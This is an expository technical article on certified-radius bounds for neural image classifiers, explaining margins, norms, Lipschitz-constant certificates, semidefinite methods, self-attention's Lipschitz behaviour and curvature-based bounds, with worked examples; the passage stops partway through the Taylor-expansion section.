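# Certified-radius bounds for neural classifiers: how tight they are, and what loose bounds can still tell us

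## What is a certified radius, and what is it compared with?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are tuned on labelled examples. Someone who knows the network can often change its answer by altering the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. A certified radius is a distance within which a proof guarantees that no alteration of a given picture, including those nobody has tried, can change the label.

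The proved distances are often much smaller than the distances at which attacks succeed. That gap has more than one possible cause.

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's. If "cat" scores 7.1 and "dog" comes next with 4.6, the margin is 2.5. A perturbation changes the label once any other class overtakes "cat".

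A large margin alone does not show that a classifier is robust, because scores have no fixed scale. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ResNet-56, an ordinary network, the margin was 10.2 at the picture itself but fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07. A network built so that its scores change slowly had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same picture.

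Those distances are measured in pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale the 256 brightness levels to the range from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any one number. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

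A perturbation of size 8/255 in L-infinity can change all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to 8 levels. A perturbation of size 36/255 in L2, about 0.14, limits the combined change across the whole picture. It can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels, or every value by about two thirds of a level. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes 36/255 as the widely used size for certificates based on Lipschitz constants.

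A certified radius means very little without its norm. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows every value to move by 8 levels, which gives an L2 length of about 1.74, roughly twelve times the L2 budget of 36/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one network had correct, certified answers on 70.6% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at 36/255 in L2, but only 21.0% of its answers survived an attack of size 8/255 in L-infinity.

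### One unknown distance, approached from two sides

The true radius of an input is the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Brau and colleagues point out that it is also the largest radius anyone could certify for that input. Nobody can compute it for most networks, so researchers bound it from below and above.

The upper bound comes from attacks. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This problem has no closed-form solution (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026), so attack programs improve a perturbation step by step, and each returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum. The smallest distance found is the attack radius. A successful attack shows that a differently labelled point exists at that distance, but failure at a given size does not guarantee that the model is safe there (Tang, 2022, *On the tightness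 of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*).

The number below is the certified radius, and here a proof has to cover every perturbation of that size. The result is an ordering:

certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ attack radius.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks and proofs as approaching the same value, with attacks over-estimating it and proofs under-estimating it.

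The natural measure of a bound's quality is the true radius divided by the certified radius, which we call the looseness factor. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) treats this ratio as an approximation ratio. The looseness factor equals 1 for a perfect bound and grows as the bound gets weaker. Because the true radius is unknown, we can directly determine only a range for the looseness factor.

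In a hypothetical example, the certified radius is 0.05 and the attack radius is 0.40. If the true radius is 0.40, the attack found the nearest adversarial example and the bound is loose by a factor of 8. If the true radius is 0.05, the bound is exact and the attack missed an adversarial example at one-eighth the distance of the one it found. If the true radius is 0.20, the bound is loose by a factor of 4 and the attack radius is too large by a factor of 2. The two factors always multiply to 8, but the certified and attack radii alone don't determine either factor.

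The range narrows only when someone finds a stronger attack or a better proof. If a stronger attack succeeds at 0.10, the looseness factor is at most 2, even though the proof is unchanged. Published ratios are also upper limits on looseness. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports proved distances 1.5 to 5 times smaller than attack distances on networks for handwritten digits, so its proofs were loose by at most those factors.

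### The linear classifier, where the radius is exact

For one kind of classifier the two sides meet. A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers by the sign of the total. In symbols the score is $w\cdot x+b$, and the true radius in L2 is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Suppose the input has two numbers, with $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and $x=(3,2)$. The score is $9+8-5=12$ and the length of $w$ is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, so the radius is $12/5=2.4$.

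The formula gives both a certificate and an attack. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$, which is at most $\|w\|$ times the length of $\delta$. Any perturbation shorter than 2.4 therefore lowers the score by less than 12 and cannot change its sign, which certifies a radius of 2.4. A perturbation that points directly against $w$ lowers the score as much as its length allows. Moving 2.4 in that direction leads to $(1.56,\,0.08)$, where the score is exactly zero, and any further step that way flips the answer. The certified radius, true radius and attack radius are therefore equal, and the looseness factor is 1.

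Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten raises the score to 120 but leaves the radius at 2.4, so a large margin doesn't by itself imply a large radius. For L-infinity, the score is divided by the sum of the absolute weights instead of $\|w\|$, which gives the same input a radius of $12/7$, about 1.71.

With more than two classes, the predicted class has a boundary with each of the others, and the true radius is the distance to the nearest boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, reduce each pair of classes to a two-class problem whose weights are the difference between the two classes' weights. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. If the runner-up's score trails by 2 and its weight difference has length 4, its boundary is 2/4 = 0.5 away, while a third-placed class that trails by 3 with a weight difference of length 10 has a boundary only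 3/10 = 0.3 away.

For a curved score function, three quantities from calculus replace $w$. The gradient is the vector of the score's slopes, one for each input number, and its length is the slope in the steepest direction. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the function can stretch a distance; for a smooth score, it is the steepest slope anywhere (global) or within a stated region (local). The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes change, and a bound on its norm limits the curvature.

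The function $x^2$ has slope 2 at $x=1$ and a Hessian of 2 everywhere. Its local Lipschitz constant between 0 and 3 is 6, but it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. A linear score has the same gradient $w$ at every point, so its Lipschitz constant is $\|w\|$ and its Hessian is zero. In more complicated networks the slope varies, and a certificate has to allow for the steepest slope the proof cannot rule out. Hu and colleagues state a Lipschitz certificate for two classes that replaces $\|w\|$ in the linear formula with this worst-case slope.

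### Why exact answers are rare

Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive units. A computer can check any single pattern quickly because the network is linear within it, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that finding the right pattern can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once. Exact verification is therefore NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows very quickly with the size of the network.

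*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Exact methods do work on small networks. Katz and colleagues tested an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs. Given an input and a perturbation size, their program either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists, so bisection can narrow the range that contains the true radius. For one input, they found that the radius was between 0.025 and 0.05 in L-infinity. For another, proving that no adversarial example exists within 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours.

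Approximating the true radius is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved this for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for every ReLU network, a certified radius within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ of the true one, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9. A particular network can still have a nearly exact bound that is quick to compute, as the linear classifier does.

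### Valid, tight, robust

A bound is valid, or sound, if it never exceeds the true radius. It is tight if it comes close to the true radius. A model is robust at an input if the true radius is large. These three properties are easy to confuse, partly because a large valid bound is enough to establish robustness. Four invented classifiers illustrate the differences, with "robust" meaning a true radius of at least 0.25.

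| Classifier | True radius | Claimed radius | Valid bound? | True ÷ claimed | Robust model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.38 | yes | 1.05 | yes |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | yes | 8 | yes |
| C | 0.05 | 0.048 | yes | 1.04 | no |
| D | 0.05 | 0.20 | no | 0.25 | no |

Comparing only the claimed radii is misleading. B and C have the same claimed radius, although B tolerates perturbations eight times larger than C does. D's claimed radius is four times as large as theirs, but the claim is false. Validity without tightness is also easy to achieve, because a certified radius of zero is valid for every classifier.

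Brau and colleagues call robustness and certifiability logically independent. In one of their examples, a model trained partly on heavily altered pictures may be very hard to fool, yet there is no way to prove it. In the other, a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, but if its inputs lie close to the boundary, the certified radii are tiny and the model is fragile. A failed certificate is therefore ambiguous. Li and colleagues note that either the input is not robust or the method is too loose to show that it is.

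A valid certificate also does not show that the label is correct. If a network confidently classifies an image of a cat as a truck, the certificate guarantees that it will classify every image within the certified radius as a truck too.

A certified radius can be invalid in practice, because a proof about real numbers may not hold for a program that rounds them. Jin and colleagues searched for adversarial examples just inside the computed radius of linear classifiers, for which the formula is exact in real arithmetic. On random linear classifiers, they succeeded more than half the time when they measured the perturbation with ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The success rate was lower, but still above zero, when they used a rigorous upper bound on the perturbation's length.

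### One input and a whole test set

A certified radius applies to one input, but published results mostly give percentages over a test set. Certified accuracy at a stated perturbation size is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least that size. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks of that size. The accuracy under the worst possible attack of that size lies between the two.

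Lai and colleagues report certified accuracy and empirical accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, for a smaller version of their network on CIFAR-10. At an L2 radius of 36/255, the certified accuracy was 69.9% and the empirical accuracy was 76.1%. The 6.2-point difference is the share of pictures with neither a certificate nor a successful attack.

The looseness factor can't be calculated from that difference alone, because the same factor can produce very different results. Suppose the attacks are perfect and every certified radius is exactly half the true radius, so the looseness factor is always 2, and let the test size be 0.1. If every picture has a true radius of 0.5, every certified radius is 0.25, so all pictures pass both tests and the difference is zero. If every true radius is 0.15, every certified radius is 0.075, so all pictures survive the attack but none is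 certified at 0.1, and the difference is 100 points. If every true radius is 0.05, all pictures fail both tests and the difference is zero again.

The gap therefore depends on how many pictures have radii near the chosen size, and on how good the bounds and attacks are. For the same network, Lai and colleagues report 40.4% certified and 62.6% empirical accuracy at 108/255, a gap of 22.2 points compared with 6.2 at the smaller size. Each picture's certified radius is the same at both sizes, but at the larger size more pictures are neither certified nor misclassified under attack.

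## How does a Lipschitz constant give a radius, and where does it lose?

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a classifier's scores can change when the input changes, so it can turn a margin into a certified radius. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how to bound the constant of a whole network layer by layer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combined such a bound with the margin to certify individual inputs on networks of up to 16 layers.

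### From scores to a radius

Let $F(x)$ be the list of class scores for an input $x$, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $F$ in L2. A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the list by at most $L\|\delta\|$:

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|\le L\|\delta\|.$$

Take the picture that scores 7.1 for "cat" and 4.6 for "dog". The label becomes "dog" only if the cat score falls by some amount $a$ and the dog score rises by some amount $b$ with $a+b$ at least 2.5. The list of scores then moves by at least $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and changes in other scores can only add to that. For a movement of fixed length $s$, the sum $a+b$ is largest when the two are equal, each $s/\sqrt2$, so $a+b$ is at most $\sqrt2\,s$. A perturbation can therefore shrink the margin by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, and the certified radius is

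$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With $L=10$, the picture has a certified radius of $2.5/(10\sqrt2)$, or about 0.177. The pair of scores moves a distance of at most $L\|\delta\|$, so the two scores can't both change by that much. A cruder argument that lets them do so puts 2 in place of $\sqrt2$ and gives only 0.125. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the $\sqrt2$ geometrically. In this example, the point $(7.1,\,4.6)$ lies $2.5/\sqrt2$ from the line on which the two scores tie. The $\sqrt2$ is specific to L2. In Brau and colleagues' general formula, it becomes 2 for L-infinity, where every score can change by the full amount at once.

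The $\sqrt2$ can itself loosen the bound, because in many networks no input change moves two scores equally in opposite directions. Consider a network with one input number $x$ and the two scores $x$ and $x/2$. Its score list moves 1.118 times as far as its input. At $x=1$ the margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is $0.5/(1.414\times1.118)$, about 0.32. The scores do not tie until $x=0$, so the true radius is 1. Bounding the difference between the scores directly avoids this loss. Here the difference is $x/2$, which has slope 0.5, so the certified radius is $0.5/0.5=1$, equal to the true radius.

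In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) certify this way, using a separate constant for each rival class and taking the smallest resulting radius as the certificate. Tsuzuku and colleagues use a version that needs less computation. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its last layer and multiply by $\|w_c-w_j\|$, the length of the difference between the last-layer weights of the predicted class $c$ and the rival $j$. The radius formula is then the linear classifier's, with the Lipschitz bound as an extra factor in the denominator.

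### A constant for one neighbourhood

The constant $L$ covers all inputs, although a certificate concerns only one input and its surroundings. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a local version. Write $g_j$ for the predicted class's score minus the score of class $j$. Along the straight path from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the change in $g_j$ is the sum of all the small changes on the way, so it is at most $\|\delta\|$ times the steepest slope on the path. The path could lead anywhere, so the proof takes the steepest slope within a ball of radius $R$ around $x$. The certified radius is

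$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{R,\ \min_{j\neq c}\frac{g_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|\le R}\|\nabla g_j(y)\|}\right\}.$$

The first $R$ in the braces caps the certified radius at the radius of the ball, because the slope limit holds only inside the ball.

Suppose a classifier takes one number as input and has one rival class, with margin $g(x)=4-x^2$. At $x=1$ the margin is 3, and it reaches zero at $x=2$, so the true radius is 1. The function has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so the global formula gives no certificate. On the ball of radius 0.5 around $x=1$, the steepest slope is 3. Dividing the margin by this slope gives $3/3=1$, but the slope bound holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius is 0.5. On the ball of radius 1, the steepest slope is 4, which gives a certified radius of $3/4=0.75$. The best certified radius is about 0.82, from the ball whose radius equals the margin divided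 by the steepest slope.

For a linear classifier the local formula is exact. For any other classifier, the hard part is the denominator, which needs a guaranteed upper limit on the gradient over a whole ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derived this limit for networks with one hidden layer and smooth units. They note that the computation grows rapidly with more layers, because the bound requires handling almost every path through the network separately. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extended the guarantee to ReLU networks, whose slopes jump where a unit switches on or off.

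Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated what separates the certified radius from the attack radius for an ordinary small convolutional network. Replacing the computed constant with an estimate of the true global constant enlarged the radius by a factor of 39.9. Using estimated local constants instead enlarged it by a further factor of 1.13, and the attack radius was 1.82 times larger still. The three factors multiply to about 82, close to the ratio of the reported medians, 0.97 for the attack radius and 0.012 for the certified radius. Their estimates of the true constants are the steepest gradients they found, and steeper ones may exist. If so, 39.9 overstates the loss from computing the constant, and the other two factors together are too small by the same proportion, so the total is unaffected.

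### Multiplying the norms of the layers

If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 4, applying both stretches them by at most a factor of 12. Szegedy and colleagues applied this rule to neural networks. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer in L2 is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and a ReLU never stretches a distance. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. It also takes little compute. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate the norms during training with about as much extra computation as adding one image to each batch, and after training the product has to be calculated only once.

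The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most comes out pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Consider

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But $W_1$ stretches the first coordinate and shrinks the second, and $W_2$ reverses both changes, so $W_2W_1$ is the identity, which has norm 1. The bound is therefore 100 times too large, which makes the certified radius 100 times too small.

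Smaller mismatches compound with depth. A factor of 2 per layer becomes a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ over ten layers. For AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, Szegedy and colleagues published bounds for eight layers, ranging from 2.75 for the first to 11 for the fifth. Their product is about 793,000. With that constant, a margin of 10 certifies an L2 radius of about 0.000009, less than 1/400 of one brightness level in a single colour value, even before counting the network's normalisation layers.

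Szegedy and colleagues themselves stressed that a large upper bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist.

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. It also introduced SeqLip, which partly accounts for how the stretching directions of neighbouring layers line up, and lowered the product bound by up to a factor of 8. For AlexNet the result was still extremely large, and the paper left open how much of it was overestimate. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues point out that SeqLip's greedy search may return a number below the true constant, which would make a certificate based on it invalid.

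### Ignoring which ReLUs are active

A second loss appears even in a network with one input, where there are no directions to misalign. The absolute value $|x|$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which is a network with first-layer weights $(1,-1)$ and second-layer weights $(1,1)$. Both weight vectors have L2 norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. The slope of $|x|$ is always $1$ or $-1$, so its Lipschitz constant is only 1.

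The slope of this network is $s_1-s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. Each is 0 or 1, so the difference lies between $-1$ and $1$. A slope of 2 would require a unit with slope $-1$, which a ReLU never has. Syed and Hu (2025) explain in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that the product bound holds for any activation that does not stretch distances, including ones with negative slopes, and does not use the fact that ReLU slopes lie between 0 and 1.

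Rewriting the network does not always help. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, proved that in L-infinity every ReLU network that computes $|x|$ has a product bound of at least 2. They take the slope of a network along a line through its input space, add the sizes of all its changes to its sizes at the two far ends, and show that the total is at most twice the product bound. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$ and the product bound is at least 2.

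The limit is stricter for functions that bend more often. A zigzag with nine corners and slopes of $1$ and $-1$ still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its total is $9\times2+2=20$, so no ReLU network can represent it with a product bound below 10. An infinite sine wave bends infinitely often, so no ReLU network with a finite product bound can approximate it closely everywhere.

Huster and colleagues add that the limit also applies to L2, because the L2 norm of a matrix never exceeds its L-infinity norm. That inequality is false, since a column of two ones has L2 norm 1.41 and L-infinity norm 1. Their theorem still holds for L-infinity, but the L2 version needs its own proof.

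Still, the obstacle is how the constant is computed, and functions with good constants exist. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures are at least 4.58 away in L2 from the nearest picture with a different label. They constructed a Lipschitz function that would certify those pictures at half that distance, 2.29, about sixteen times the usual test radius of 36/255. The function uses a cone around every known example and would probably fail on new pictures, so it proves only that the known examples are far enough apart to allow such radii.

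Their experiment also suggests this. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on handwritten digits and penalised its product bound. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified radii. A heavier penalty reduced accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the radii, on the training images as much as on new ones. A network that had memorised its training data would have done well on the training images, so this network seems to have lacked the flexibility to fit them with a small product bound.

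### What semidefinite programming recovers

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues built the missing fact about ReLU slopes into the proof. Compare two inputs to the network. If the number entering a ReLU differs by $v$ between them, the number leaving it differs by some $z$ between 0 and $v$. Either way,

$$z\,(v-z)\ge0.$$

Their method, LipSDP, gives every ReLU a non-negative weight $\lambda_i$ and looks for the smallest $\rho$ such that

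$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2\ \ge\ 2\sum_i\lambda_i\,z_i\,(v_i-z_i)$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and $z$, including combinations that the network could never produce. Here $\Delta x$ is the change in the input and $\Delta y$ the change in the output, which is linear in the $z_i$. For changes that the network can produce, the right-hand side is never negative. The left-hand side then cannot be negative either, and so $\sqrt\rho$ is a Lipschitz constant.

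For $|x|$, let the input change by $d$. The inputs to the two ReLUs change by $d$ and $-d$, and their outputs change by $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the network's output changes by $z_1+z_2$. With both weights equal to 1 and $\rho=1$, the left-hand side minus the right-hand side simplifies to $(d-z_1+z_2)^2$, which is never negative. LipSDP therefore proves the exact constant of 1, while the product bound gives 2.

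The weights also recover some of the tightness lost by multiplying the layers' constants. With ReLUs between the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ above, weights of 0.01 for the first unit and 100 for the second give a constant of 1 instead of the 100 that multiplication gives. This requires a separate weight for each neuron, as in LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer is faster because it uses one weight per layer, but the best constant it can prove in this example is about 50.

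A further variant adds constraints that couple pairs of neurons. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues present it as the most accurate, but its central inequality is wrong. The inequality requires the difference between two ReLUs' output changes to lie between zero and the difference between their input changes. If one ReLU's input rises from 1 to 2 and another's rises from $-3$ to $-1$, the input changes differ by $1-2=-1$, but the output changes differ by $1-0=1$. The two variants without coupling do not depend on this inequality.

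Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a large matrix of unknowns must never give a vector a negative squared length. Standard solvers handle such problems in polynomial time, but the running time grows quickly with the size of the network. In the 2019 experiments, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000, so six times the neurons took over 140 times as long. It handled a network with 50,000 neurons in 500 layers in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting the network into blocks of five layers and multiplying the blocks' constants, which brings back some of the loss from multiplication.

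Later methods reduce the cost in different ways:

| Method | How it saves time | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Chordal-LipSDP | splits the large matrix condition into equivalent smaller ones | no accuracy; still a semidefinite program |
| ECLipsE-Fast and its extensions | use explicit formulas for the weights | the best choice of weights |
| LipLT | rewrites each activation and computes a bound recursively | some accuracy against LipSDP |

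Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) introduced the first of these methods in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*. Its speed advantage grows with the depth of the network. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues introduced LipLT and prove that it is never worse than the product bound. They describe semidefinite methods as limited to small models.

Syed and Hu explain that the product bound corresponds to one choice of weights in LipSDP, so the best choice never gives a looser bound. ECLipsE-Fast chooses better weights without a solver by letting each layer's weight depend on the layers before it. Syed and Hu searched among several such formulas and lowered an already improved bound on the Lipschitz constant from 18.79 to 17.32 (8 percent) on a trained digit classifier with 100 neurons per layer, and from 74.57 to 67.64 (9 percent) on a random network with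 100 layers. The best formula depends on the network.

None of these global methods uses the network's biases. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$ is flat between $-1$ and $1$ and has slope 1 outside. Its slope would be 2 if both units were active at once, but the first is active only above 1 and the second only below $-1$. The biases, both $-1$, do not appear in LipSDP's condition, so the program has to allow for both units being active and cannot prove a Lipschitz constant below 2. Huster and colleagues describe the same fault in an earlier semidefinite method for two-layer networks.

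### Using a global constant at one input

Near $x=3$ the second of those units is off, and a proof restricted to that neighbourhood can assume so. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) applies this idea layer by layer, working out which values can reach each unit when the network's input stays inside a given ball. A ReLU that receives only positive values there has slope 1, and one that receives only negative values has slope 0. Narrower slope ranges give a smaller constant. When the ball is small enough, the bound approaches the steepest slope at its centre, and no valid local constant can be smaller than that slope. The method also breaks the large semidefinite program into a sequence of small ones, so computation time grows only linearly with depth.

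Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global constant is likely to give loose bounds for good classifiers. A good classifier's scores are nearly flat across each class and change sharply between classes, so the global constant reflects the sharp transitions even at inputs far from them. Suppose the margin is 1 everywhere within a distance of 0.9 from an input, then falls with slope 10 to reach zero at a distance of 1. The global constant of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.1. The local formula certifies 0.9, because the margin is constant within that distance. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones, whereas Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated a factor of 1.13 for their network.

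Self-attention, a common type of layer, has no global Lipschitz constant in its standard form. It is the central operation of the transformer, the design behind language models and many image classifiers. It replaces each element of a sequence, such as a word or an image patch, with a weighted average of all the elements. In the standard form, the weight that element $i$ puts on element $j$ depends on their dot product, which is passed through an exponential and scaled so that the weights add up to 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that no finite constant holds over all inputs, in any of the usual norms.

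Their argument is short if each element is a single number. The weights are then proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$ for some constant $a$. When $x_i=0$ they are all equal, and the output for element $i$ is the plain mean. A small increase in $x_i$ shifts weight towards the larger elements, and the further apart the elements lie, the more that shift moves the average. The slope of the output with respect to $x_i$ works out as

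$$a\cdot\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N,$$

and nothing limits the variance. With $a=1$ and the elements $0$, $t$ and $-t$, the slope is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and about 6,700 for $t=100$.

A global certificate of the form margin/($\sqrt2\,L$) is therefore unavailable for such a layer when its inputs are unrestricted. Restricting the inputs to a fixed range, such as that of pixel values, makes the constant finite, but its value then depends on the range. Kim and colleagues point out that any smooth function is Lipschitz on a closed, bounded set. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) collects several bounds for attention inside a ball and notes that they grow with sequence length and the size of the inputs.

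The other option is to change the layer. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the squared distance between elements, and required the two weight matrices used in the comparison to be equal. The new layer has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, but their upper bound on its L2 constant still grows with the sequence length $N$, roughly as $\sqrt N\log N$.

### Assuming the steepest slope, all the way, in the worst direction

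Even an exact local Lipschitz constant can give a certified radius smaller than the true one. For the margin $4-x^2$ at $x=1$, the exact steepest slope in the best ball gives a certified radius of 0.82, but the true radius is 1. The slope rises from 2 at the input to 4 at the boundary, with an average of 3, while the certificate applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole distance. Second-order bounds use a limit on the curvature so that they can start from the gentler slope at the input.

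A certified radius can be loose even when the Lipschitz constant is exact, because the constant measures how fast the margin can change without regard to whether the change helps an attacker. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and the margin $1-x_1+10\,|x_2|$, and the starting point is $(0,0)$. Moving along $x_2$ changes the margin ten times as fast as moving along $x_1$, but it increases the margin in both directions. The nearest point where the margin reaches zero is $(1,0)$, at a distance of 1. The local Lipschitz constant in every ball around the starting point is the length of the gradient, $\sqrt{1+100}$ or about 10.05, so the certified radius is just under 0.1.

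In trained networks, steep slopes often extend only a short distance from the input. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) perturbed AlexNet's inputs in the directions that the local constants identify. Those directions changed the output more than most, but over larger distances the output changed far less per unit of perturbation than the local constant allows. The factor of 1.82 in Tsuzuku and colleagues' estimates comes from this loss, though it also includes any failure of the attack to find the nearest adversarial example. For a network trained on attacked pictures, the factor exceeded 2.4. When they trained a network to enlarge its own certificates, it fell to 1.15, and the two earlier factors fell to 1.42 and 1.02.

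If a score has Lipschitz constant 1, its certified radius equals the true radius only when the score changes at a rate of exactly 1 all the way from the input to the nearest boundary point. The signed distance to the boundary meets this condition, and its magnitude is the true radius. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, used this kind of reasoning to ask when Lipschitz certificates can be complete. They are complete if, for every decision boundary, some score function produces that boundary and certifies exactly the inputs with a true radius of at least a chosen size $\epsilon$. This is possible if the score may be any Lipschitz function.

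Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, a certificate for a ReLU network can't cover exactly the inputs that are robust at radius $\epsilon$ if the decision boundary has a corner. The certificate covers the inputs whose margin is at least a fixed number. The network is piecewise linear, with one linear piece for each pattern of active ReLUs, so the edge of the certified set is made of finitely many flat pieces. These can't match the edge of the robust set, which includes a curved section of points at distance $\epsilon$ from the corner.

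The margin $\max(x_1,x_2)$ shows the effect. It has Lipschitz constant 1, and its boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. At $(0.9,\,0.9)$ the certified radius is 0.9, but the nearest boundary point is the corner, 1.27 away. With 100 inputs, all equal to 0.9, the certified radius is still 0.9, but the true radius is 9. In general, the looseness factor at such a corner reaches $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs that meet there.

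Leino also calculated how much of the space near the corner is affected. In a cube with sides of length $\epsilon$ placed against the corner, no point gets a certificate of size $\epsilon$. The share of the cube that really lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary is

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\cdot\frac1{2^d},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. That share is 79% in two dimensions, 52% in three and 0.25% in ten. In ten dimensions, then, nearly every uncertified point in the cube is in fact robust at that size. The calculation concerns an idealised corner with perpendicular faces, and Leino did not measure how many inputs of a trained network lie near one.

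A larger network can reduce the problem by rounding each corner with many small faces. But this uses capacity that doesn't help represent the decision boundary, and Leino warns that the extra size may make robustness generalize less well to new inputs. He proposes instead building networks from smooth units, which can produce curved level sets directly.

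## What does a Taylor expansion add?

A Lipschitz certificate has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere in a region, but computing the exact slope at the input takes little compute. We can therefore estimate the radius by dividing the margin over a rival class by the length of the margin's gradient at the input. If the margin $m$ is 2 and its gradient has length $g=4$, the estimate is $m/g=0.5$. For a linear classifier, the estimate equals the true radius.

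For any other classifier the estimate guarantees nothing, because the slope can steepen on the way to the boundary. For the earlier margin $4-x^2$ at $x=1$, the estimate is $3/2=1.5$, but the true radius is 1. A Taylor expansion describes a function near a point by its value, slope and curvature. It turns the estimate into a certificate if we can prove a limit on how fast the slope changes. This expansion is in the input, whereas the 2026 bound linking flatness to robustness uses an expansion in the network's weights.

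### Adding a curvature bound

Suppose the norm of the margin's Hessian never exceeds $K$. The slope then changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, so at distance $t$ from the input it is at most $g+Kt$. Adding up these slopes over a distance $r$, the margin can fall by at most $gr+\tfrac12Kr^2$. The label cannot change while that is less than $m$, and setting the two equal gives the certified radius

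$$r=\frac{2m}{g+\sqrt{g^2+2Km}}.$$

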